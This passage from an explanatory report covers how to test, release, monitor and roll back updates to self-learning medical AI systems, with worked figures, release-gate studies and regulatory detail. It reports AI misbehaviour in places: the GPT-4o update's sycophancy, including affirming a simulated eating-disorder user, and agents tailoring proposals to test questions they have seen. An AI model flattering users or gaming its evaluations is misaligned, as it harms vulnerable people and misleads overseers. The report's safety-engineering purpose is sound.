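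### Repairs and regressions

A repair is a question that an update turns from wrong to right, and a regression is one that it turns from right to wrong. The score shows only the difference between them:

change in score = (repairs − regressions) / number of questions

An update that answers five more questions correctly overall could have fixed five wrong answers and broken no right ones, or fixed 45 and broken 40. The second update would worry a clinic much more, because doctors may have come to rely on the system for those 40 questions.

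*MedSkill-E²* (2026) reports both counts for medical agents after an automatic process revised their skills, the written procedures they follow. Across 261 task outcomes with three models, there were 117 repairs and only five regressions. But one model, Atria-Dawn-Preview, got worse at screening clinical evidence, falling from ten correct tasks out of 13 to eight. Two of its three regressions there were on versions of a task about the same acute gout study, and the third was on a study of urinary incontinence. Most of them concerned whether the study's design made it eligible. The other two models got all 13 tasks right after the update. Thirteen tasks are too few to prove much, but an operator who saw only the overall total would not have known to investigate the decline.

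Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, built a release gate around these counts. In each round, a pipeline proposes one new version, runs it on a set of development tasks and lists what it repaired and what it broke. One candidate for an agent that uses software tools repaired 42 tasks and broke 28. The simple rule would have released it for its net gain of 14, but the gate rejected it. Zhang also ran the pipeline with and without the gate on web-browsing tasks:

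| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks repaired | 214 | 230 |
| Tasks broken | 18 | 95 |
| Releases that broke too many tasks | 0 | 4 |
| Final score on new tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |

The version without the gate scored slightly higher in the end, so an operator who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to use the gate. In a clinic, though, a new error is probably more dangerous than an old one, because a doctor who has seen the system handle metformin well for months may have stopped checking its advice.

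### Why the gains run out

*Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks repairs and regressions over many rounds for four methods by which agents revise their own memory systems. The test questions were about long conversations rather than medicine. In each round, an agent tests the current version, diagnoses its failures and revises something that all the questions share, such as the search settings or the prompt for writing answers. The method keeps the revision if the score rises.

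The researchers first retested unchanged versions. Between two tests of the same version, about 3% of outcomes flipped in systems scored by word overlap, and about 10% in systems scored by a language model. In one system they examined closely, most of the flips occurred because the system wrote new answers for each test. When the model graded the same answers twice, only 0.4% of its verdicts changed. Depending on the method, 50% to 96% of accepted revisions changed the score by no more than this variation between tests could explain. Some of those gains may have been real, but a single test could not show which.

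The repairs also dwindled. In one system, each revision repaired 8.7% of the questions in the first half of a run and 1.2% in the second half, while the share it broke rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. In 16 of 18 combinations of method and test, the later revisions broke at least as many questions as they repaired. A simplified version of Fang and colleagues' formula, which leaves out noise, explains why:

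change in accuracy ≈ (1 − p)·φ·r − p·h

Here p is the current accuracy, φ the share of failures that the update targets, r the share of those that it repairs, and h the share of correct answers that it breaks. As a system becomes more accurate, it has fewer errors to repair and more correct answers that an update can break. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and an update targets half of its failures, repairs 40% of those and breaks 4% of the correct answers. The system gains 6 percentage points of accuracy and loses 2.8. Once it is right 85% of the time, the remaining failures may have little in common, so the next update targets only a fifth of them. At the same repair and breakage rates, the system gains 1.2 points and loses 3.4.

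In the systems that the researchers examined in detail, 427 of the 499 regressions were on questions for which the revision had changed the retrieved text. A medical team has similar shared parts, so a new instruction to the Summarizer meant to fix answers about kidney disease also affects answers about pregnancy.

Fang and colleagues then made three changes to one of the methods:

- It tests each version twice and replays the failures, so the agent knows which ones recur.
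- After each revision, a separate session looks at what the revision repaired and broke, and tries to narrow it.
- The method keeps a revision only if the repairs that hold up in both tests outnumber the regressions that do. The researchers call this paired acceptance.

With all three changes, accuracy on new questions rose by about 3 to 5 points over the starting version. The unmodified method gained about as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The clearer benefit was that the gain varied less between runs. In the main experiment, its standard deviation was 0.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the unmodified method. A clinic updates its system only once from any given starting point, so it would have good reason to prefer the more predictable method.

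### Bio-creep

A version that costs less or handles a new guideline may be worth releasing even if it is slightly worse in some other respect. In that case, the tester sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss on a measure that they will accept. The version passes if the test shows with reasonable confidence that any loss is smaller than the margin.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what happens when a company repeatedly passes such a test. The FDA had just proposed letting companies release updates under a plan agreed beforehand. The researchers used two measures and a margin of five percentage points, and required each update to improve at least one measure.

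Their measures were sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom a test identifies as ill, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it identifies as healthy. For questions about metformin, sensitivity could be the share of unsuitable patients for whom the system advises against the drug, and specificity the share of suitable patients for whom it allows it.

Suppose the first update makes the system more permissive. Sensitivity falls by 2.5 points and specificity rises by 1.25. The second makes it more cautious and does the reverse. Each update stays well within the margin and improves one measure, but after the pair both measures are 1.25 points lower. After 20 updates that alternate in this way, the change in each measure is:

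10 × (−2.5) + 10 × 1.25 = −12.5 points

A system that began at 79% on both measures would now be at 66.5%, although every version passed its test. This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before it.

When the researchers simulated this pattern, the gate had too little data to approve every proposal. It approved about nine updates on average, and both measures fell by about seven points. A company acting in good faith could cause such a decline by trying to make its software simpler or cheaper, or by repeatedly fitting its model too closely to the training data.

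### Which earlier version to test against

In that simulation, the gate compared each proposal only with the version then in use. Feng and colleagues tried several other policies under different conditions. The first two columns of results give sensitivity at the end of the simulation, and the last gives average sensitivity over the whole period.

| Policy | Proposals slowly deteriorate | Proposals improve, then worsen and improve by turns | Every proposal is a large improvement (average) |
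|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Testing against the first version prevents a long decline below the starting point, but the standard is low if that version was weak. In the second simulation, the first version had a sensitivity of about 70%, so later versions could lose much of what the system had gained and still pass. Testing against every approved version avoided both problems but caused delays, so patients waited longer for the benefit when every proposal was a large improvement.

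Every statistical test has some chance of approving a bad version, and those chances add up over many tests. The researchers' error budget limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a window of 15 rounds. Spread evenly, the budget gives each test little more than a 1% chance of error, so the gate needs stronger evidence for each approval. If the budget had to last forever, each test's share would become too small for the gate to approve anything, so old tests eventually drop out of the count. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the system comprehensively every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic gate.

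The policy also assumes that patients and medicine stay much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the policy finished with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a system that never changed, though the gap averaged about two percentage points over the whole period. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) therefore proposes a method that learns how readily to approve new versions. It runs several approval policies side by side, from releasing everything to releasing nothing, and gives more weight to those that have worked best on recent patients. The system can also abstain for a fixed penalty, as a question-answering system would by referring the question to a specialist. If the population does not change too abruptly, the method limits how much worse the average result can be than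 always abstaining.

Feng tested a learning gate on the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, using a model that predicted deaths and was due for retraining every quarter. Releasing every retrained model without testing it gave the best results, and the gate gradually moved toward doing the same. A strict gate would mostly have delayed good updates. But nobody could have known this in advance. The dates in the records were also blurred, which may have hidden some of the drift.

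A clinic would have trouble using the method for written advice. The method needs confirmed outcomes for a new batch of patients in every round. It also combines the predictions of several versions into a weighted average, which isn't possible with written text.

### Betting on the new version

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a gate that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With its standard settings, it works like this:

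1. The old and new versions answer the same question.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, the gate ignores the question.
3. The gate keeps a score that starts at 1. If only the new version is right, it multiplies the score by 1.5. If only the old version is right, it multiplies the score by 0.5.
4. If the score reaches 20, the gate releases the new version. If the questions run out first, the old version stays.

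Seven straight wins bring the score to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. With one loss, the new version needs 10 wins, and with two losses it needs 11.

The score is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets half of their current wealth on the new version each time. If the new version is no better than the old one, the bet is at best fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above one dollar, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. This limits the chance of a false release to 5%, however often the operator checks the score. With an ordinary test, an operator who checked after every question and stopped at the first favorable result would make errors much more often than the test's nominal 5%.

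ZayxShawn tried the gate on small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, that revised their own prompts for school mathematics and science questions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so one large improvement was available. On the mathematics test, the simple rule accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help on a separate set of questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on the same test, of which 72% to 100% were false improvements, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well in both experiments, so much of the benefit seems to come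 from comparing the versions on the same questions.

The gate can also reject real improvements. At these settings, a new version's score tends to grow only if it wins more than about 63% of the questions that only one version gets right. A version that makes three repairs for every two regressions wins only 60%, so its score tends to shrink even though it is better than the old version, and adding more questions doesn't help. If the gate bet a fifth of the score each time instead of half, such a version would usually pass, but only after roughly 150 repairs and regressions. A clinic might be content to reject such a version anyway.

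The 5% limit on false releases applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. If an operator tests 20 useless candidates, the expected number of false releases could be as high as one, and the chance of at least one could be about 64%. The limit also doesn't cover the risk that an agent tailors its proposals to test questions it has seen before. The gate gives every win and loss equal weight, so a misspelt drug name counts as much as a fatal dose.

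### Patients whose results change

Even an update that improves accuracy changes the advice for some patients. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) examined who these patients are, using about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. A simple model predicted which of them would have a week with more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar. The researchers divided the records into six periods and retrained the model after each one.

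Up to 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. Some of these flips were presumably corrections, but they were not spread evenly across groups of patients. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. They were also less stable for older children than for younger ones, and for girls than for boys. Overall accuracy did not always reveal these differences. A release gate should therefore report repairs and regressions for each group as well as in total, although the figures for small groups are less certain.

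In the same study, retraining on all past data raised the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, to about 0.65, compared with about 0.61 for a model that never changed. Retraining on only the newest period's data did no better than never retraining. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that updates are necessary but need continuous monitoring.

### How many cases it takes to detect a rare harm

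The most important regressions may be too rare for any of these gates to detect. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are dangerous, and an update raises this to 1.5%. A service that answers 1,000 questions a day would then give five more dangerous answers daily. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the clinic needs about 6,100 judged answers from each version, assuming the two versions answer different questions. Specialists would need about 1,000 hours to judge both sets at five minutes per answer, and one in five updates this harmful would still pass.

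The numbers depend heavily on how common the harm is and how much it increases:

| Dangerous answers before | Dangerous answers after | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 540 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 6,100 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 128,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 62,000 |

Based on the first row, the clinic could save work by testing each version on risky questions, such as those about drugs that are unsafe in kidney failure. Perhaps one in ten answers to such questions is dangerous, so the clinic could detect a 50% increase in that rate with 540 cases per version. But the test would cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, so it would miss a new error about a drug that nobody considered risky.

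Giving both versions the same questions also helps. Suppose the update makes 0.75% of answers newly dangerous and 0.25% newly safe, which again raises the share of dangerous answers by half a percentage point. The clinic can then detect the change with about 2,500 questions. Specialists only have to judge answers where the two versions give different advice, because the same advice is equally dangerous from either version. If the advice differs on 10% of the questions, they have 250 pairs of answers to read.

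*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this idea into a formal test. In replays of updates to conventional classifiers and small language models, the test needed a median of 327 labels for updates that required any, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. More than half of the harmless updates passed without any labels, because the old and new versions disagreed too rarely for the update to have done much damage.

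The guarantee does not cover free text that a person or model has to judge. Two versions may word the same advice differently, or their answers may be nearly identical except that one leaves out a condition. A program that compares texts by meaning could classify "Metformin is suitable" and "Metformin is suitable if the eGFR is above 45" as the same advice. A clinic could have a language model sort the pairs of answers into same and different, but specialists would need to check a sample of those marked the same.

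### A system that changes with every case

A system whose memory gains 200 entries a day changes too often to give 6,100 answers from one version. The clinic could test a frozen copy, but if judging the answers took a month, the live system would by then have about 6,000 new entries that the test did not cover.

If the clinic tested each entry separately, a harmful entry that the agents rarely retrieve would satisfy almost any non-inferiority margin. An entry retrieved for one question in 1,000 can raise the overall rate of dangerous answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet 200 such entries added in a single day could raise it by up to 20 points if all of them were bad and they affected different questions. That is an extreme case of bio-creep, with steps too small for any test to detect. PACE would not solve the problem either. If all 200 entries were useless, its 5% limit on false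 acceptances would still allow up to ten a day on average. A good entry would also have trouble passing, because only about eight in 8,000 ordinary questions would be affected by it. Somebody would have to write test questions for each entry to give the gate enough evidence.

It is more practical to collect the entries, add them to a copy of the system and test that copy as a whole. The agents must not write to memory during the test. The clinic should compare the new version with the earlier approved versions as well as the current one, and repeat the test to measure how much the results vary by chance. If the new version passes, the clinic adds all the entries to the live system together. This is a scheduled update, even if the system wrote every entry itself.

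Testing before release delays useful corrections. For an urgent one, such as a drug withdrawal, the clinic could let a clinician approve the entry immediately, test it on questions about that drug and include it in the next full test. It would need to limit the number of these entries between full tests, because each one makes the last test a less reliable guide to how the live system performs. How often the clinic can run the full test depends mainly on its specialists' time. Testing two versions, each on 540 risky questions, takes about 90 hours of judging, so a clinic that can spare those hours every month can release a tested version monthly.

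## Rollback after a bad update

Even a careful release gate passes some harmful updates, so the clinic needs a way to take one back.

Rollback means returning the system to an earlier version known to be acceptable. Suppose an update has added the false rule about halving the metformin dose, and a doctor complains about one answer. The operator could correct that answer, but the system would give the next patient the same advice. Deleting the rule would leave in place anything the system had derived from it. Switching the system off would stop the harm, but it would also stop everything useful the system does. A rollback restores the whole earlier version, including parts that nobody suspects the update damaged.

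Google's response to a similar problem shows the limits of correcting single answers. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that the company had removed some AI-written summaries from its search results, including some on the normal ranges for liver tests, after a Guardian investigation found them misleading. Slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

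### What the operator has to save

A rollback is possible only if the operator saved every part that shapes the answers.

| Part | What to save with each release | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file and a list of the training data | The old model is gone, or nobody can retrain it without the bad cases |
| Prompts | The exact wording for every agent | Old lessons meet new instructions |
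| Memory | A full copy, with the embeddings | Lessons that the system merged or deleted stay lost |
| Document collection | Every document, with its date | The same question retrieves different text |
| Routing | The router's file or prompt, and the list of specialists | Different specialists answer |
| Vendor's model | The exact version, and how long the vendor will offer it | The old prompts run on a new model |
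| Provenance | The origin of each entry, and the entries behind each answer | Nobody can tell how far a fault has spread |

The parts should be restored together, because nobody has tested March's memory with April's prompts. But restoring everything also undoes later corrections. If a regulator withdrew a drug in April, restoring the March documents brings back the recommendation to use it, so the operator has to add the warning again before the old version goes live. And if the vendor has retired the old model, as happened to Facchini during the hiring audit, the operator may have no complete version to restore.

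*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that saves a copy of an agent's whole memory each time the agent writes to it. An operator can restore a copy by its number or by describing the wanted state in words, such as "before the Paris trip". On two sets of test conversations, the tool matched the description to exactly the right copy only 21% and 33% of the time, so a clinic should restore copies by number.

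The researchers also tried leaving the memory alone and telling the model to answer as if the later information had never arrived. A small Llama model given this instruction scored 2% on questions about one set of conversations, compared with 36% after a real restoration. A stronger model would probably follow the instruction better, but the difference is large. When the tool restores an old copy of the memory, it deletes all the later ones. A clinic should keep them to investigate the fault and recover any good lessons.

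Frequent copies also help the operator find when a fault appeared. If a memory gains 200 entries a day and a copy is saved after every entry, there are 6,000 copies after a month. An operator who knows a question that exposes the fault can test the middle copy, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. About 13 tests will find the entry responsible, provided that the fault stayed once it appeared and the answers do not vary much by chance.

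### Why deleting the bad entry is not enough

A deleted error can come back when the system writes a new rule from cases it handled under the old one (error reproduction). The error may also remain in summaries and other rules. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced source items in six existing memory systems. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items stayed available to the agents, depending on the system and the type of change.

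Their own method works in four steps:

1. Withdraw the bad item and everything derived from it.
2. Rebuild the derived items from sources that are still valid.
3. Test each rebuilt item.
4. Return an item to use only if it passes and every rebuilt item it depends on has passed too.

The method left no affected item in use, but only because the researchers had a complete record of where each item came from. When they removed 1% of the links from that record, 18% of the affected items stayed in use. When they removed 5%, 62% did. Presumably one missing link can hide every item further down the chain. The method also rebuilt only some of the items it withdrew. Depending on the test, 5% to 45% of those it might have repaired went back into use.

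Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, found a similar problem within a single running session, where an agent also keeps summaries, plans and stored calculations. Deleting the memory record did not change how often the agent revealed the deleted information. Telling the agent to forget looked successful on one test question, but six differently worded questions always brought the information out. When the researchers removed the original text instead, the agent still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of sessions, without ever repeating the words. To confirm that a false rule is gone, a clinic therefore has to ask questions that would expose it, because the rule can still affect answers when a search of the memory no longer finds its wording.

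Their remedy is to restore the state from just before the information arrived and replay the rest of the session without it. If the session has T steps and the information arrived at step τ, then:

steps to replay = T − τ + 1

If an error enters at step 90 of 100, the system has to replay only the last 11 steps. In the paper's tests, this worked as well as starting again, with up to nine times less recomputation. The method cannot undo anything the agent has already done outside the session, such as sending a message.

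### One wrong rule, ten cases and two new rules

Suppose the clinic saves a snapshot of the memory on 28 February. In March the system stores 60 new items, including rule A: "below an eGFR of 30, halve the metformin dose." The system then retrieves rule A in ten cases. In seven it wrongly recommends halving the dose, and in three it correctly advises stopping the drug, perhaps because an agent also retrieved the drug's label.

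Later, a model draws two rules from these cases. Rule B, that half doses are safe in severe kidney disease, is false. Rule C, that the doctor should ask about recent vomiting or dehydration, is sound, because both can suddenly worsen kidney function. The other 47 items, including the specialist's note that most local urinary infections resist the usual drug, are unrelated to rule A.

At the end of March, a pharmacist notices rule A. The operator has four options:

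| Action | Bad items left | Good items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete rule A | 8: seven cases and rule B | None |
| Delete rule A and everything derived from it | None | 4: three cases and rule C |
| Restore the February snapshot | None | 51: those four and the 47 unrelated items |
| Withdraw all 13 affected items, then correct or rebuild them | None | None, if the repairs succeed |

Restoring the snapshot is the quickest way to remove every error, and it works even without provenance. But the system will again suggest the antibiotic that the specialist crossed out. Deleting all the derived items loses less, although *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) warns that this can destroy items that other parts of the memory share. For example, if rule C had also drawn on 20 sound cases, it would still be deleted because of its link to ten doubtful ones.

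The fourth option takes a specialist's time. The ten cases still contain correct facts about the patients, so the specialist can replace the seven wrong recommendations and approve the other three. A model can then rewrite rule C from the corrected cases. Each case needs a list of the rules shown to the agents when the system answered. Wang and colleagues keep this list even after deleting the rules, so that the record of which rules were shown in each case isn't lost. Someone still has to read the cases, because the list shows only that an agent saw a rule, not that the agent followed it.

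A clinic could combine these options by restoring the snapshot immediately, then adding back the 47 unrelated items and any repaired ones after a test. This might take a day or two with complete provenance records. Without them, someone would have to read all 60 items, or thousands in a busier system.

### Undoing changes to the weights

Restoring an old copy of the weights is as exact as restoring an old copy of the memory. But removing one lesson and keeping the rest is easier with stored rules, because an operator can find a rule's entry and delete it. A lesson learned in training is spread across weights that also encode everything else the model has learned.

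Zhao and colleagues compared ways to remove withdrawn information from a trained skill, in this case a model with 7 billion weights that used software tools. Retraining on the remaining data passed their checks 92.5% of the time but took 8.4 times as much computing as their preferred method, which passed 84.9% of the time. So a clinic that trains on its own cases should save each version's weights and the list of cases used to train it. It could then return to the last good version and retrain without the bad cases.

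If the false lesson reached both the memory and the weights, the operator has to repair both. In another of their tests, repairing only the memory stopped the outdated items from being used, but the score for how well the model itself suppressed the information rose only from 9% to 12.5%. Repairing only the weights raised that score to 86%, yet 83% of later actions still used outdated information. After both repairs, no actions used outdated information and the score stayed at 86%.

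Researchers have studied how to repair an agent's memory less than how to repair its weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, classifies 112 of 435 works as dealing with recovery. Nearly all of them are about removing information from weights rather than tracing what an agent derived from a bad memory.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The operator has to notice a fault before rolling back the update that caused it. Useful signals include complaints, how often clinicians override answers, and how often answers lack a source. An operator of a learning system should also watch how often agents retrieve each new rule. If they suddenly start retrieving a rule for one answer in 50, it deserves a check even if nobody has complained. Testing the system daily with a short set of questions with known answers can reveal a sudden failure or an unannounced change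 by the vendor.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes thresholds for releasing new versions of a multi-agent marketing assistant. A program checks five signals: completed tasks, remembered context, speed, safety and cited evidence. If all five meet their targets, the version goes ahead. If one narrowly misses, the version waits for a person to review it, and if one falls below 70% of its target, the program rejects the version. In 38 test runs before release, the program found two versions bad enough to reject, both of which would have passed without the check on cited evidence.

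A clinic could use the same three decisions for a live system, but it would need stricter thresholds. The safety target was 95%, so automatic rejection required a score below 66.5%. A clinic should withdraw a medical system long before it fails a third of its safety tests.

Setting a stricter threshold is hard. Suppose a specialist judges 100 randomly chosen answers a day, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each, and the clinic raises an alarm if five or more are dangerous. When 1% of answers are dangerous, a false alarm will occur about once every ten months. If the share jumps to 10%, the alarm will almost certainly sound on the first day, but if it rises only to 1.5%, the average wait is 57 days. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause many more false alarms.

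The operator can reduce the danger by running a new version alongside the old one. Both receive every question, but users see only the old version's answers. Specialists then compare the answers where the two versions disagree. The new version needs its own copy of the memory so that what it learns does not affect the live version. This approach cannot show how doctors would respond to the new advice, and any follow-up question will be about the old version's answer.

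Staged release comes next. The new version answers perhaps 5% of questions, and the operator increases the share if nothing goes wrong.

### Counting the wrong answers

The harm from a bad update depends on how many answers it affects before somebody withdraws it:

extra wrong answers = answers per day × rise in error rate × days in use

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a day, and an update raises its error rate by 0.5 percentage points. That adds 50 wrong answers a day, or 700 in total if the clinic takes 14 days to find and remove the fault.

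Fourteen days may be optimistic. If the clinic relied on the daily alarm described above, detection would take 57 days on average, with about 2,850 extra wrong answers in that time. If the new version answered only 5% of questions, there would be about 140 extra wrong answers. The alarm would take no longer, provided that the specialist still judged 100 of the new version's answers each day. Staged release works here because the specialist judges a fifth of the new version's answers instead of a hundredth.

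Rolling back an update doesn't undo its effects on patients. A woman with an eGFR of 26 may still be taking half a dose of metformin a month after the rule is removed, and the advice may still be in her notes. The clinic should tell her doctor, and the doctor may need to tell her.

Finding the affected patients is difficult if the clinic knows only that the error rate rose. The service gave 140,000 answers in those 14 days. If the update raised the rate of dangerous answers from 1% to 1.5%, it caused about 700 of the 2,100 dangerous answers, but the clinic can't tell which 700 from the rate alone. The clinic could rerun every question on the restored version and compare the answers. If 10% differed, specialists would need nearly 1,200 hours to read the 14,000 pairs.

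A good log greatly reduces this work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which memories an agent retrieved for each question, where they came from and which answers or later memories they influenced. If the log shows that the agents retrieved the faulty rule for 900 questions, checking those answers would take 75 hours. Without a log, the clinic might have to warn everyone who used the service during the fortnight.

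### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is unusually well documented because the company published two accounts of what went wrong. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered and agreed with people too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits the case to Bloomberg.

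OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained the training in more detail. OpenAI had the model write answers, scored them with several reward signals, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

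Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. ChatGPT's memory of a user also increased sycophancy in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

Before release, the update generally scored well on the standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and released the update, which it later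 called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the standing instructions in the model's prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days.

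OpenAI then promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try updates early and announce even small changes.

Several of these lessons apply to medicine. Changes that had each looked beneficial caused harm together, which is another reason to test the complete system. Trying an update on a few users helps only if somebody measures more than their approval. An experienced pharmacist's unease should be enough to delay a release, even if the pharmacist cannot yet say what is wrong. A clinic could also make a quick change to the prompt, instructing its agents to refer all metformin questions to a specialist while it prepares the rollback.

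A bad update to a medical system would probably take longer to detect than ChatGPT's flattery did. Flattery is easy to notice, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. A patient who receives the wrong dose may have no reason to complain, and a clinic has far fewer users. OpenAI also had a previous version to restore, because the update was a separate release. A system that learns after every case has no obvious last good version unless its operator has been saving and testing copies.

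### Withdrawals in medicine

There seems to be no published account of a clinic rolling back a question-answering system that had learned a bad lesson. The closest medical cases involve simpler software. One is Emano Flow, a phone app that estimates urine flow from sound. According to an FDA (2026) recall record, the app recorded at 48,000 samples a second from 22 March to 29 May 2026, although its developers had trained the model on recordings at 44,100. Every recording in those ten weeks therefore gave biased results. An automatic check of the recording rate would have revealed the mismatch, but checking the model's weights would not have, because the problem was in the input.

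RegDataLab's *Z-0583-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) lists another recall, of a device that helps doctors assess possible skin cancers. The maker warned of incorrect results or delayed referrals and counted nine affected units out of 343. The notice does not list an update as the cause.

Recall figures miss some of the faulty AI that companies withdraw. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of recalls that left out software updates not labelled as recalls, so it would not count a company that quietly replaced a bad version. The study's lead author said that the vast majority of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a similar pattern among 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA, where those with no information about supporting clinical studies were more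 likely to be recalled. Neither finding proves that trials prevent recalls, since companies that run trials may be more careful in other ways.

Healthcare providers can now also report AI errors to ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network could reveal a fault that looks like an isolated mistake at each clinic. This would help most with frozen systems, where every clinic runs the same version. If each clinic's copy has learned different things, other clinics may learn very little from one clinic's report.

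## What medical-device and AI law allows

Even a clinic that can test its updates and roll them back needs to know whether the law allows them. In the United States and the European Union, this depends first on whether the system counts as a medical device. If it does, changes that could affect safety generally need outside approval, either one at a time or through a plan agreed beforehand. If it does not, device law does not limit how the system learns.

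### When software is a medical device

American law defines a device largely by its purpose, so software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be one. Congress narrowed this definition in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the law now excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To be excluded, the software must meet several conditions, including that it make its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them.

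The system would probably qualify for this exclusion if it advised a doctor not to start metformin in the man with an eGFR of 43 and showed the passage from the drug label. It would not qualify if it gave the same advice to the man himself, because he is not a health professional.

Learning could weaken a system's claim to the exclusion. If the system answers from a stored rule but has discarded the cases behind it, the doctor cannot review the basis for the answer. A company that wants to stay outside FDA regulation therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to keep records of where each rule came from.

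Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a device also depends on its intended purpose, but there is no equivalent exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. A program that only searches documents is not a device, while one that advises on a particular patient's treatment usually is. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do, so a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, must examine it. The metformin system might therefore need no approval for use by doctors in the US but need a notified body's certificate in the EU.

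### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA usually assesses a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay much the same. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change normally has to apply again. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed a manufacturer to submit an optional predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

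The FDA has issued two final versions of its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, both titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The first appeared in 2024 and the current one in 2025. Both divide the plan into the same three parts. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the 2025 version, like the 2024 one, includes a decision flowchart and six worked scenarios. The details below come from the 2024 version.

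The plan begins by describing the changes, which the FDA wants to be limited in number, specific, and testable by the manufacturer. The description should state how often changes will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every site will get the same ones. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data, accepting a new source of the same kind of input, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. All changes must keep the device within its intended use.

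The modification protocol covers the data, retraining, testing and release of each update. The manufacturer sets the pass mark beforehand and keeps the test cases away from the model's developers. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one, which helps guard against bio-creep. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, it records the failure and does not release the change. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a rollback plan, and whether it will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters.

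The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination. The problem with OpenAI's sycophantic update came from the combined effect of its changes.

Like the software, the plan has a version number. The FDA cites this number and the plan's title in its authorisation letter. A device can have only one authorised plan at a time, and changing the plan generally requires a new application. The label should tell users that the device has a plan, and describe each change to the device once the manufacturer has made it.

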